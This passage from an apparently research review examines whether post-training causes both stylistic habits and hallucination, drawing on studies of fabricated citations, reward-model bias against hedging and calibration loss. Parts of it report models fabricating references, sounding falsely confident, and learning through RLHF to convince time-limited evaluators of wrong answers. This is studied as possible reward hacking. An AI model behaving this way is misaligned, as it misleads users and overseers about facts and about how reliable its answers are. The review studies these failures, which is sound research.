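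Causal claims about post-training are sometimes made without comparing models before and after it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies the habit of denying one description in order to assert another ("This is not a tool. It is a revolution.") and describes RLHF as probably the decisive source. However, it compares people only with instruction-tuned models, so base models might use the pattern too. It also acknowledges that its attribution to RLHF extends Juzek and Ward's findings about words to a sentence pattern.

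### A null result on four pairs of models

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that post-training does not make style worse. The study covers 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided its frequency in 1,000 outputs from a model by its frequency in a sample of 100,000 human documents, so that a ratio of 1 means a match. Averaging the 24 ratios gave these results for four pairs of models:

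| Model | Base | Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Average overuse rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes from this that alignment training neither creates nor amplifies the distortion. The lack of significance is poor evidence for that conclusion, because the test did not find even a thirteenfold rise significant.

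The p-value is probably high because a single feature dominates the OLMo average. OLMo-Instruct used headers at 2,097 times their baseline frequency, and across 24 features that ratio contributes about 87 of the average of 104.60. A t-test divides the average change by its standard error, and one extreme value inflates both. If one feature rose and the other 23 did not change, the t-statistic would be exactly 1 and the p-value about 0.33, however large the rise. A test on the logarithms of the ratios, or a separate test for each feature, would be much more informative.

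Mahapatra's figures for base models are harder to reconcile with the idea that pretraining matches human frequencies. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate. The baseline may explain part of this. It comes from The Pile, a broad collection of text that Mahapatra uses as a proxy because Llama's own corpus is not public, while the models wrote mostly expository prose. Mahapatra calls this mismatch "context shift" and considers it the fundamental source of the largest ratios. A change in what people ask for has the same effect. Llama-3.1's corpus may also have included text by earlier chatbots, from which the base model could have learned "delve into".

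Two of the base models can be compared with samples of their training corpora, and the results differ. Pythia-410M, trained on The Pile, has an average ratio of 1.13, while OLMo-1B, trained on Dolma, has an average ratio of 8.08. Pythia's features also differed from the baseline in both directions, 15 of the 24 by more than 10%, but these differences partly cancel out in the average.

Mahapatra also trained four copies of Pythia-410M with different penalties for overconfident predictions. Without a penalty the average ratio was 0.63, and with a weak one it was 0.96. The strong penalty that Mahapatra recommends gave 0.78 but raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, from 48 to 787. The experiment shows that the pretraining objective can affect style, but the strong penalty also made the model very bad at predicting text.

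### The em dash

Models in Mahapatra's sample used em dashes at 18.4% of the baseline frequency on average, although the em dash is probably the best-known supposed sign of machine writing. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 1.29 times the baseline. The sample consists largely of small open models, so the results don't contradict reports that large commercial models overuse em dashes, but they do show that not all language models do.

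Goedecke says in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5 did not overuse the dash, whereas GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. If so, it is hard to explain the overuse by how all such models generate text, for instance by arguing that a dash saves tokens or leaves more ways to continue the sentence, since GPT-3.5 also wrote one token at a time.

Raters may have preferred dashes. Goedecke checked whether their dialect could explain this, and found that dashes made up only 0.022% of words in a sample of Nigerian English, compared with about 0.25% in English generally. This is evidence against the dialect theory, but raters could still have liked the conversational tone. Goedecke also mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company added more dashes because people liked them. If this account is accurate, it is the most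 direct evidence available, though it includes no detail about how OpenAI did this.

Goedecke favours the explanation that companies began to scan printed books between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and that many of these were from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when writers used more dashes. But dashes peaked at about 0.35% of words around 1860, so a model trained only on prose from that year should use them about 1.4 times as often as modern writers. This is far too little to explain a tenfold rise, unless later training specifically pushed the model towards the books' style. Goedecke also asks why the models don't otherwise sound like *Moby-Dick*, and calls the explanation largely speculation. The cause is still unknown, and newer models may also inherit the habit from machine-written text in their training data.

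### Confidence before and after

The best-known comparison on the factual side is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which measured the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability assigned to answers and the share of them that were correct, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

Other studies suggest that post-training distorts this information without erasing it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that raising the temperature of a model trained with RLHF largely restored its calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that when such models were asked to state their confidence as part of the answer, the stated figures were usually better calibrated than the underlying probabilities.

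If raising the temperature restores calibration, post-training must have concentrated probability on the leading options. This concentration could also make a favourite phrase more frequent, so it is a possible shared mechanism. But, like a lower sampling temperature, it would barely affect errors about facts the model never learned. Researchers have to count false statements to find out whether post-training produces more of them.

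### Fabricated citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counted the references that models invented at successive stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at what the proxy stands for. The suspicion is that raters reward answers that look well sourced but seldom check the sources, so training teaches models to produce references whether or not they exist. Naboulsi publicly registered his hypotheses and most of his analysis before he queried any model.

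His 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third ask about well-known works or cases, a third about obscure but real ones with between 2 and 49 citations, and a third about works that do not exist, so any reference is wrong. He put all the questions to 12 open checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from three families: Tülu 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each family had a base model, a version after SFT, a version after DPO and the final release.

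Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts: the question alone, a request for at least two citations, an invitation to admit uncertainty, and a request for a long answer that did not mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search judged those that the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest.

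On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and across all 15 the rate rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Most of the increase was already present after SFT. In the original 12 checkpoints, SFT multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10, and the DPO and final versions both had about 17 times the base odds.

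These figures don't mean that base models are more careful. They hardly cite at all. The table gives Naboulsi's rates for all questions and prompts together, and its last column divides the share of answers with a fabricated citation by the share with any citation:

| Model | Stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabricated, as a share of citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
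| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | about 62% |
| | SFT | 54.9% | 34.1% | about 62% |
| | DPO | 76.1% | 49.4% | about 65% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | about 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | about 44% |
| | SFT | 61.5% | 35.6% | about 58% |
| | DPO | 79.8% | 51.1% | about 64% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | about 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | about 48% |
| | SFT | 66.6% | 28.5% | about 43% |
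| | DPO | 84.1% | 40.7% | about 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | about 48% |

In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, answers with citations were about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after. In the smaller Tülu 3 the likelihood rose, but answers with citations also came to contain more of them, about 1.8 instead of 1.2, which gave each answer more chances to include a fabricated one. The comparison is rough because the base models cited sources in few answers (about 190 for OLMo 2) and perhaps on different questions. Still, post-training seems mainly to have taught these models to cite, and much less to have made their citations worse. Citing sources is partly a matter of style, so a stylistic habit may have led to false statements here.

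Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions, but the results did not support this. A model is unlikely to remember either an obscure work or a nonexistent one, so a lack of knowledge should affect both the same way. He reasoned that a model that had learned to game a reward would treat them differently, since an honest answer to each looks different. On the 12 checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose only 1.09 times as fast per stage on obscure questions as on well-known ones, a difference that was not significant (adjusted p = 0.36).

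That result was inconclusive because the study had 12 checkpoints instead of the 23 in the registered plan, which gave it only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had specified. He therefore added the three checkpoints, under a rule fixed before he collected them, which raised the chance to 83%. The ratio was then 0.93, slightly in the wrong direction. Fabrication rose broadly, and the pattern that would have suggested reward hacking did not appear.

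The strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, mostly because the base models stopped citing. These changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. With 15 checkpoints, the difference is 41.5 points, but the base models' rate barely falls. The rate for the added Qwen2.5-72B base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it might in a post-trained model, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

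A request for citations also tends to lengthen an answer, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. The prompt that asked for at least three full paragraphs without mentioning sources controlled for this. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers to that prompt, compared with 73.8% when asked for citations (the averages here use slightly different weights). The 28-point gap means length alone cannot explain the effect, but the number of citations explains a good part of it. Across 15 checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28.

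By contrast, adding one sentence that invited the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication. Across all 12 checkpoints, the fabrication rate fell from 55.0% to 13.9% for nonexistent works and from 29.4% to 8.2% for obscure ones. This suggests that many of these fabrications depend on how the model interprets the prompt, as well as on what it knows.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, with no information about whether the sources existed. He trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on pairs of answers from OLMo 2's base and final versions. It scored the final version's answer higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so it was rewarding quantity rather than convincing detail.

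This shows that a careless evaluator could favour the models that fabricate more, but not that any developer used one. Half the answers in the preference model's training set came from base models and half from post-trained models, so it appears to have learned how post-trained models cite rather than what human raters like.

In the last experiment, Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones in Tülu 3 8B. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random item from one class above a random item from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.95 on ordinary statements but 0.43 on real and fabricated citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on new questions. The activations therefore carry a signal that goes with fabrication, but it differs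 from the one that separates true from false statements in general. Naboulsi had planned this test for a 70-billion-parameter model but could run it only on a compressed copy of the 8B model.

His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that tries to supply the citations a user asks for, without being able to look them up, will invent some even if training never rewarded invention. The length control does not address this, because asking for citations is an instruction.

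The measurements have weaknesses too. Naboulsi labelled all the hand-checked citations himself, so we don't know how often a second person would agree. In one check, the judge was right about 48 of the 60 citations it had called fabricated. The judge's behaviour also changed during the run. The share of verdicts it reached without any checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9% and later came back down, while the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there.

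Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected some training stages more than others, so the comparisons between stages are more reliable than the absolute rates. A hand check also showed that 8 of 20 citations the databases had confirmed were fabricated, and he had the judge re-examine 6,852 such citations. Without that correction, the gap between the citation prompt and the length control is 13 points instead of 28. The models range from 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none is a commercial chatbot.

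### What changes between two checkpoints

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by changing the training text, introducing a reward or a set of preferences, and teaching the model to treat a prompt as a request. Comparing the model before and after measures the combined effect of these changes. Comparing successive checkpoints helps somewhat to separate them. Most of the rise in fabricated citations came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate examples and uses no reward, so a reward applied to these models cannot be the whole cause. A reward could still have contributed indirectly if models already trained on human preferences wrote some of the examples.

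The same prompt can set a base model and an Instruct model different tasks, so some of the measured difference between them may come from the task. Naboulsi gave every checkpoint the same wording, but a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Juzek and Ward's half-abstracts suit a base model better because it continues text by default. However, an Instruct model may treat a half-abstract as a writing assignment and respond in the style it uses for assignments.

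The behaviour of Qwen2.5-72B suggests that a model labelled "base" may have been trained on more than ordinary text. A developer may have mixed questions and answers, or the output of other chatbots, into pretraining. The difference between the base and chat versions would then understate the effect of this material.

Researchers could measure both failures in the same answers. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints are public, and the answers in which Naboulsi counted false references could also be searched for overused words. If both became more frequent at SFT, that would link them to the same training stage, but not necessarily to the same training examples. Naboulsi says that proving a reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. A similar experiment would be needed to prove that a reward causes overused words, or that the example answers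 used in SFT cause either failure.

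## What human raters and reward models prefer

A reward can cause both fabricated claims and overused words only if it favours both. The usual explanation for how it could is that raters respond to form when they cannot check content, and reward models trained on their choices do the same.

### How training amplifies a preference

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the quantity that developers maximise is

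average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability),

where both averages run over the new model's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best possible model is

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the distribution on the right the target. The quantity above equals β log Z minus β times the average of log(new probability / target probability). That last average is never negative, and it is zero only when the new model matches the target. DPO aims at the same optimum.

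Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain "delve" and that, all else equal, these answers earn a reward Δ higher than the rest. The odds of the word appearing start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(Δ/β). If Δ is twice β, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 and the word appears in about 7% of answers. If Δ is five times β, they grow by a factor of 148 and the word appears in about 60%.

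The arithmetic is the same for an unhedged claim. Suppose that, on questions it can't answer, a model states a guess flatly 1% of the time and otherwise hedges or abstains. If flat guesses earn Δ more reward, they also rise to 7% or 60% of answers. A more realistic starting point might be 50%, in which case a Δ of twice β raises them to 88%. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but it hallucinates more often, because a false guess without a hedge is a false statement presented as fact.

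This makes the reward a shared amplifier, which is weaker than a shared cause. The formula amplifies whatever earns a reward, and raters might like flat claims for one reason and "delve" for another. A preference for one feature can also make another more common, but only within limits. Suppose that raters dislike hedges and don't care about "delve", which the starting model uses in 2% of its flat answers and 0.5% of its hedged ones. If training raises the share of flat answers from 50% to 88%, "delve" goes from 1.25% of answers to 1.8%, and it can never pass 2%. Juzek and Ward found a 29-fold rise in "underscore" between Llama's base and Instruct models. A preference for confidence could indirectly cause a rise that large only if the word appeared mostly in a kind of answer that the base model rarely gave.

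Raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment chose the text with more overused words 52.4% of the time. In the usual preference model, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. By the formula, with β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, texts rich in these words would become about 2.6 times as common relative to the others. A 29-fold rise would need a β of about 0.03, or a gap three and a half times as large. The raters' preference therefore seems too weak to explain the rise in one round of training, though several rounds would multiply the effect, and a reward model might exaggerate the preference.

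### What raters miss in assertive text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well overall scores reflect errors. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

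They then changed the tone. Hidden instructions told five models to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and a baseline condition had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error according to each group, leaving out refusals:

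| Tone | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts had the most errors on the careful count, but crowdworkers found the fewest errors in them. Cautious texts may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The people who designed the experiment did the careful count themselves, on at most about 60 texts per tone, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

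The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is not long to look for several kinds of error in two texts, so they may have judged accuracy by the tone instead of checking the facts.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness for its own sake, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with quality, but unlike assertiveness, it had little effect on error-spotting, and crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones. Preferring complex language and believing confident claims may therefore be separate biases, although raters tended to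 see complex texts as more assertive.

The bias depends partly on whether raters are asked to look for errors. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and those scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the scores of people who had not looked for errors. But raters can only penalise the mistakes they notice, and they noticed few in the authoritative texts.

### Reward models and expressions of doubt

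A model can sound confident by adding "I'm certain" or just by leaving out "I think". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested these separately by giving an open reward model from OpenAssistant 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86, so expressing certainty also lowered the score, though by less than hedging did.

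The preference data used to train this reward model showed the same ordering, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and texts with expressions of certainty slightly less often. Zhou and colleagues had expected annotators to favour certainty, but concluded instead that annotators were biased against uncertainty.

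The reward model seems to have turned this slight human bias into a large difference in reward. Under the usual preference model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged statements implies that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Part of the increase may come from the test, because a hedge makes up much more of a one-line reply about a capital city than of a long answer.

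In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw the opening words of a chatbot's answer to a hard question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers whose openings expressed certainty. A reward that only removes hedges can therefore lead people to treat guesses as facts, even if the model never says it is certain.

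*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The researchers measured how often each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The OpenAssistant model lost 9.4 points, and the newer ones lost between 22.6 and 30.6.

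The leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of the mathematics questions. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI also strongly favoured the unhedged version in mathematics, but on one set of factual questions it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

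In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models also favoured high ratings, regardless of the answer's quality. Fein and colleagues used ratings of "low", "medium" and "high", and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model favoured and whether the model had identified the correct answer. An ideal reward model would have a high correlation, but the results ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

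These reward models may still contain the information needed to reward hedges properly. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed that direction from its activations. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. On one set of factual questions, before the change, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured plain wording for the correct answer 99% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 87% of the time when it had not. After the change, the figures were 74% and 23%.

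The blanket penalty on doubt had hidden a useful signal, and removing it did little harm to the reward model's other judgements. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected reward, so whether doing so would reduce hallucination is unknown. If the model hallucinated less but still overused the same words, that would be good evidence that hallucination and unintended style are separable.

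### Length, format and familiar wording

Length is the best-known bias of form in reward models, but it no longer has a consistent direction. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They compared both versions with wrong solutions of ordinary length. The table also gives the average penalty for hedging from the earlier test:

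| Reward model | Chose concise correct solution | Chose long correct solution | Penalty for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

The older reward model barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones unless the correct answer was longer, whereas the four newer models did worse when it was longer. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. All four newer models penalize hedging more than the older one does, so correcting a style bias may not correct a bias that encourages false confidence. However, because this evidence compares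 different models, it does not isolate the effect of the correction.

Current reward models can still favor longer answers. On the more varied prompts of RewardBench 2, length and score had a correlation of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied the effects of length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They created pairs of answers in which one had more of a given feature, and found that preference models favoured that answer in over 60% of cases. The models' choices conflicted with people's about 40% of the time. In the training data, these features had a slight negative correlation with human choices, so raters cannot have preferred all of them.

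Headings and lists can present true or false claims, and vagueness may even reduce false statements, because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Flattery is more dangerous when it means agreeing with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where the model otherwise scored the correct answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations did not solve this, because it also weakened agreement with users who were right.

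Another possible bias is towards text that simply sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better, and that this helps explain why chatbots give such similar answers. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability),

where α is positive if raters favour text that the starting model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula for the best possible model gives

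new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Training therefore affects the choice among equally good answers the way a lower sampling temperature would. If α equals β, training squares each answer's probability and then rescales the results to sum to one, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5.

A preference for typical text could explain stock openers, which are already common. It explains "underscore" and "nuanced" less well, because both were rare in Llama's base model and such a preference should usually make rare words rarer. They might still become more common if they were the most likely choice in the places where they appeared.

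A preference for typical text does not clearly encourage hallucination either. Suppose a model asked for an unknown birthday says "I don't know" 5% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates, so that "I don't know" is much more likely than any single date. If α equals β and all the answers have equal true quality, squaring and renormalizing the probabilities raises abstention from 5% to about 50%. The effect would be smaller if the model had many ways to abstain, but the example shows that the same bias can make style more uniform and false guesses less common.

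Familiarity can also mean resemblance to a particular language model. For 4,800 chatbot answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the median for the other models in the group. This measures whether an answer sounds more like one model, such as Qwen, than like the others. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure. The correlations could be positive or negative, and their average magnitude was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

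A reward model might therefore push a chatbot towards another model's habits even if no rater chose them. The correlations don't establish this, because some models may also write better answers, but they suggest that reward models can learn a preference for a style from machine-written training text as well as from human taste.

### What happens after training on approval

Biases in a reward model matter only if training passes them on to the language model. Zhou and colleagues compared three OpenAI models (a base model, one after SFT and one after RLHF), and Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. When asked to indicate how sure they were, the base and SFT models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, whereas the RLHF models did the reverse. This is consistent with the reward suppressing hedges, but the reward model also gave low scores to expressions of certainty, which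 should have made those rarer too. Training may have discouraged hedges more strongly, so the models usually expressed certainty when a prompt demanded one or the other.

Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the Cohere model Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models also differ in size and training data. It does show that models can earn high ratings with different degrees of assertiveness.

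The clearest evidence that human approval can rise without a rise in accuracy comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators had limited time to judge answers to difficult reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

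In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study indifference to truth by comparing what a model claims with a measure of what it internally believes. If the claims don't depend on the beliefs, the model scores high on their "Bullshit Index", whether or not a particular claim is false. They found that RLHF made this indifference worse. They also tracked empty rhetoric and unverified claims, so the study covers both style and factual reliability. But empty rhetoric is a much broader category than an overused word, and a model could produce more empty rhetoric and more unverified claims because training rewarded each separately.

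Preference training has also reduced some falsehoods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the trained models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can check such an answer against the prompt without knowing anything about the subject, so the reduction fits the explanation that raters rely on form when checking is hard. However, the trained models had also gone through SFT, so preference training may not account for all of the reduction.

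If the explanation is right, the same training could reduce invented details in a summary and increase them in an answer about an obscure court case. Naboulsi's simple preference model, which rewarded citations without checking whether they existed, is an extreme version of the court case example. Raters can see the style of both the summary and the answer, so whether style improves or worsens is a separate question.

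### A model of an agent that confuses fluency with accuracy

In the cases so far, falsehoods became more common only when the reward favoured some feature of them. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model might learn to hallucinate even when raters approve of true answers more often. They consider an idealised agent that chooses between two kinds of answer. One is false but fluent and confident, and raters approve of it with probability F. The other is true but perhaps less fluent, and raters approve of it with probability T.

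The agent has a mistaken picture of the raters. It assumes that if fluent falsehoods win approval with probability θ, true answers must win it with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent the possibility that raters like both, or neither. From experience it settles on the θ that best fits the approval it has received, which is

θ = f × F + (1 − f) × (1 − T),

where f is the share of its answers that are fluent falsehoods. It then chooses fluent falsehoods if θ is above 0.5 and true answers if θ is below 0.5.

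Suppose that raters approve of 80% of true answers and 60% of fluent falsehoods, but an agent assumes that the two approval rates add up to 100%. If it always tells the truth, it estimates the approval rate for falsehoods, θ, at 0.2 and keeps telling the truth. If it always produces fluent falsehoods, it estimates θ at 0.6, infers that true answers would get only 40% approval, and keeps producing falsehoods. An agent that starts with more than 75% fluent falsehoods will settle on them, even though true answers would get more approval.

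If raters approve of less than half of the true answers and less than half of the fluent falsehoods, the agent has no stable choice, because low approval of the kind it is giving raises its estimate of the other. True answers are the only stable choice when raters approve of more than half of them and less than half of the fluent falsehoods. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately would settle on true answers as long as their approval rate, T, was higher than the rate for fluent falsehoods, F.

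The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the agent's mistaken assumption, which the standard RLHF objective does not require. The reward model scores each answer, and under the formula for the optimal model, a true answer that scores higher than a false one gains probability relative to it. If the two kinds of answer competed directly for a rater's choice, F and T would add up to 1, so the agent's assumption would be correct and the trap would disappear. The trap arises only when raters approve each answer on its own and the learner treats fluency and accuracy as opposites.

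Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, without training any of them. Users' questions contained factual errors, and each model chose repeatedly between agreeing with the user and correcting the mistake. Its prompt included the ten most recent choices and whether each had earned a reward. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and Xu and colleagues varied the chance of a reward for each option. The models reliably settled on correcting the mistake when only correcting was usually rewarded. When both options were usually rewarded, some runs settled on agreement, and when neither was, the models switched back and forth.

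The theory predicts these patterns, but so does a much simpler rule, which is to repeat a choice that earned a reward and switch after one that did not. A model could follow that rule without any belief about fluency and accuracy. The experiment tested agreement with users, and Xu and colleagues extend its conclusions to hallucination because their theory uses the same equations for both problems. They did not measure whether a model trained on a real reward gets stuck producing fluent falsehoods, or whether its vocabulary changes when it does.

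## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data or the reward

Researchers can isolate a cause by training the same model several times and changing only one part of the training setup, which they cannot do by comparing checkpoints. They have mostly changed the facts in the example answers or the reward for "I don't know", and few have also measured style.

### Example answers with facts the model doesn't know

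The example answers used in SFT may contain facts that the model never learned. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and others have conjectured that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by controlling how many of the examples contained facts new to the model.

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer at temperature zero and sampled 16 more at temperature 0.5. A fact was HighlyKnown if the temperature-zero answer was always right, MaybeKnown if it was sometimes right, and WeaklyKnown if only sampled answers were ever right. If all 170 answers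 were wrong, the fact was Unknown. About 36% of the facts were Unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and measured each version's accuracy on separate test questions. Every version answered all the questions, so lower accuracy meant more false answers.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When Unknown facts made up half the data, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% within the first five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce every training answer, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Removing the Unknown facts barely changed the peak but prevented most of the later decline.

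A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same for Unknown facts. In a half-and-half dataset, learning all the Unknown facts should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which is also the size of the decline from 43.0% to 38.8%.

A model trained for 50 passes on Unknown facts alone answered only 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at its best checkpoint. It answered 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so it had lost a lot of well-established knowledge without getting better at new questions.

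The variation most useful for identifying causes kept the same questions but replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". At its best checkpoint, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the test questions, it was right on 36%, wrong on 22% and abstained on 41%, while the model trained on the original answers was right on 43% and wrong on 57%. Errors fell by more than half and accuracy fell by about seven points, and longer training barely changed either figure.

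So the example answers can determine whether a model guesses, at least for one model and one kind of short question. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure style, and answers of a few words can't vary much in style.

### Learned guessing or damaged memories

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Their best evidence is that the harm spread to kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders. The effect on these other kinds of question was weaker, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

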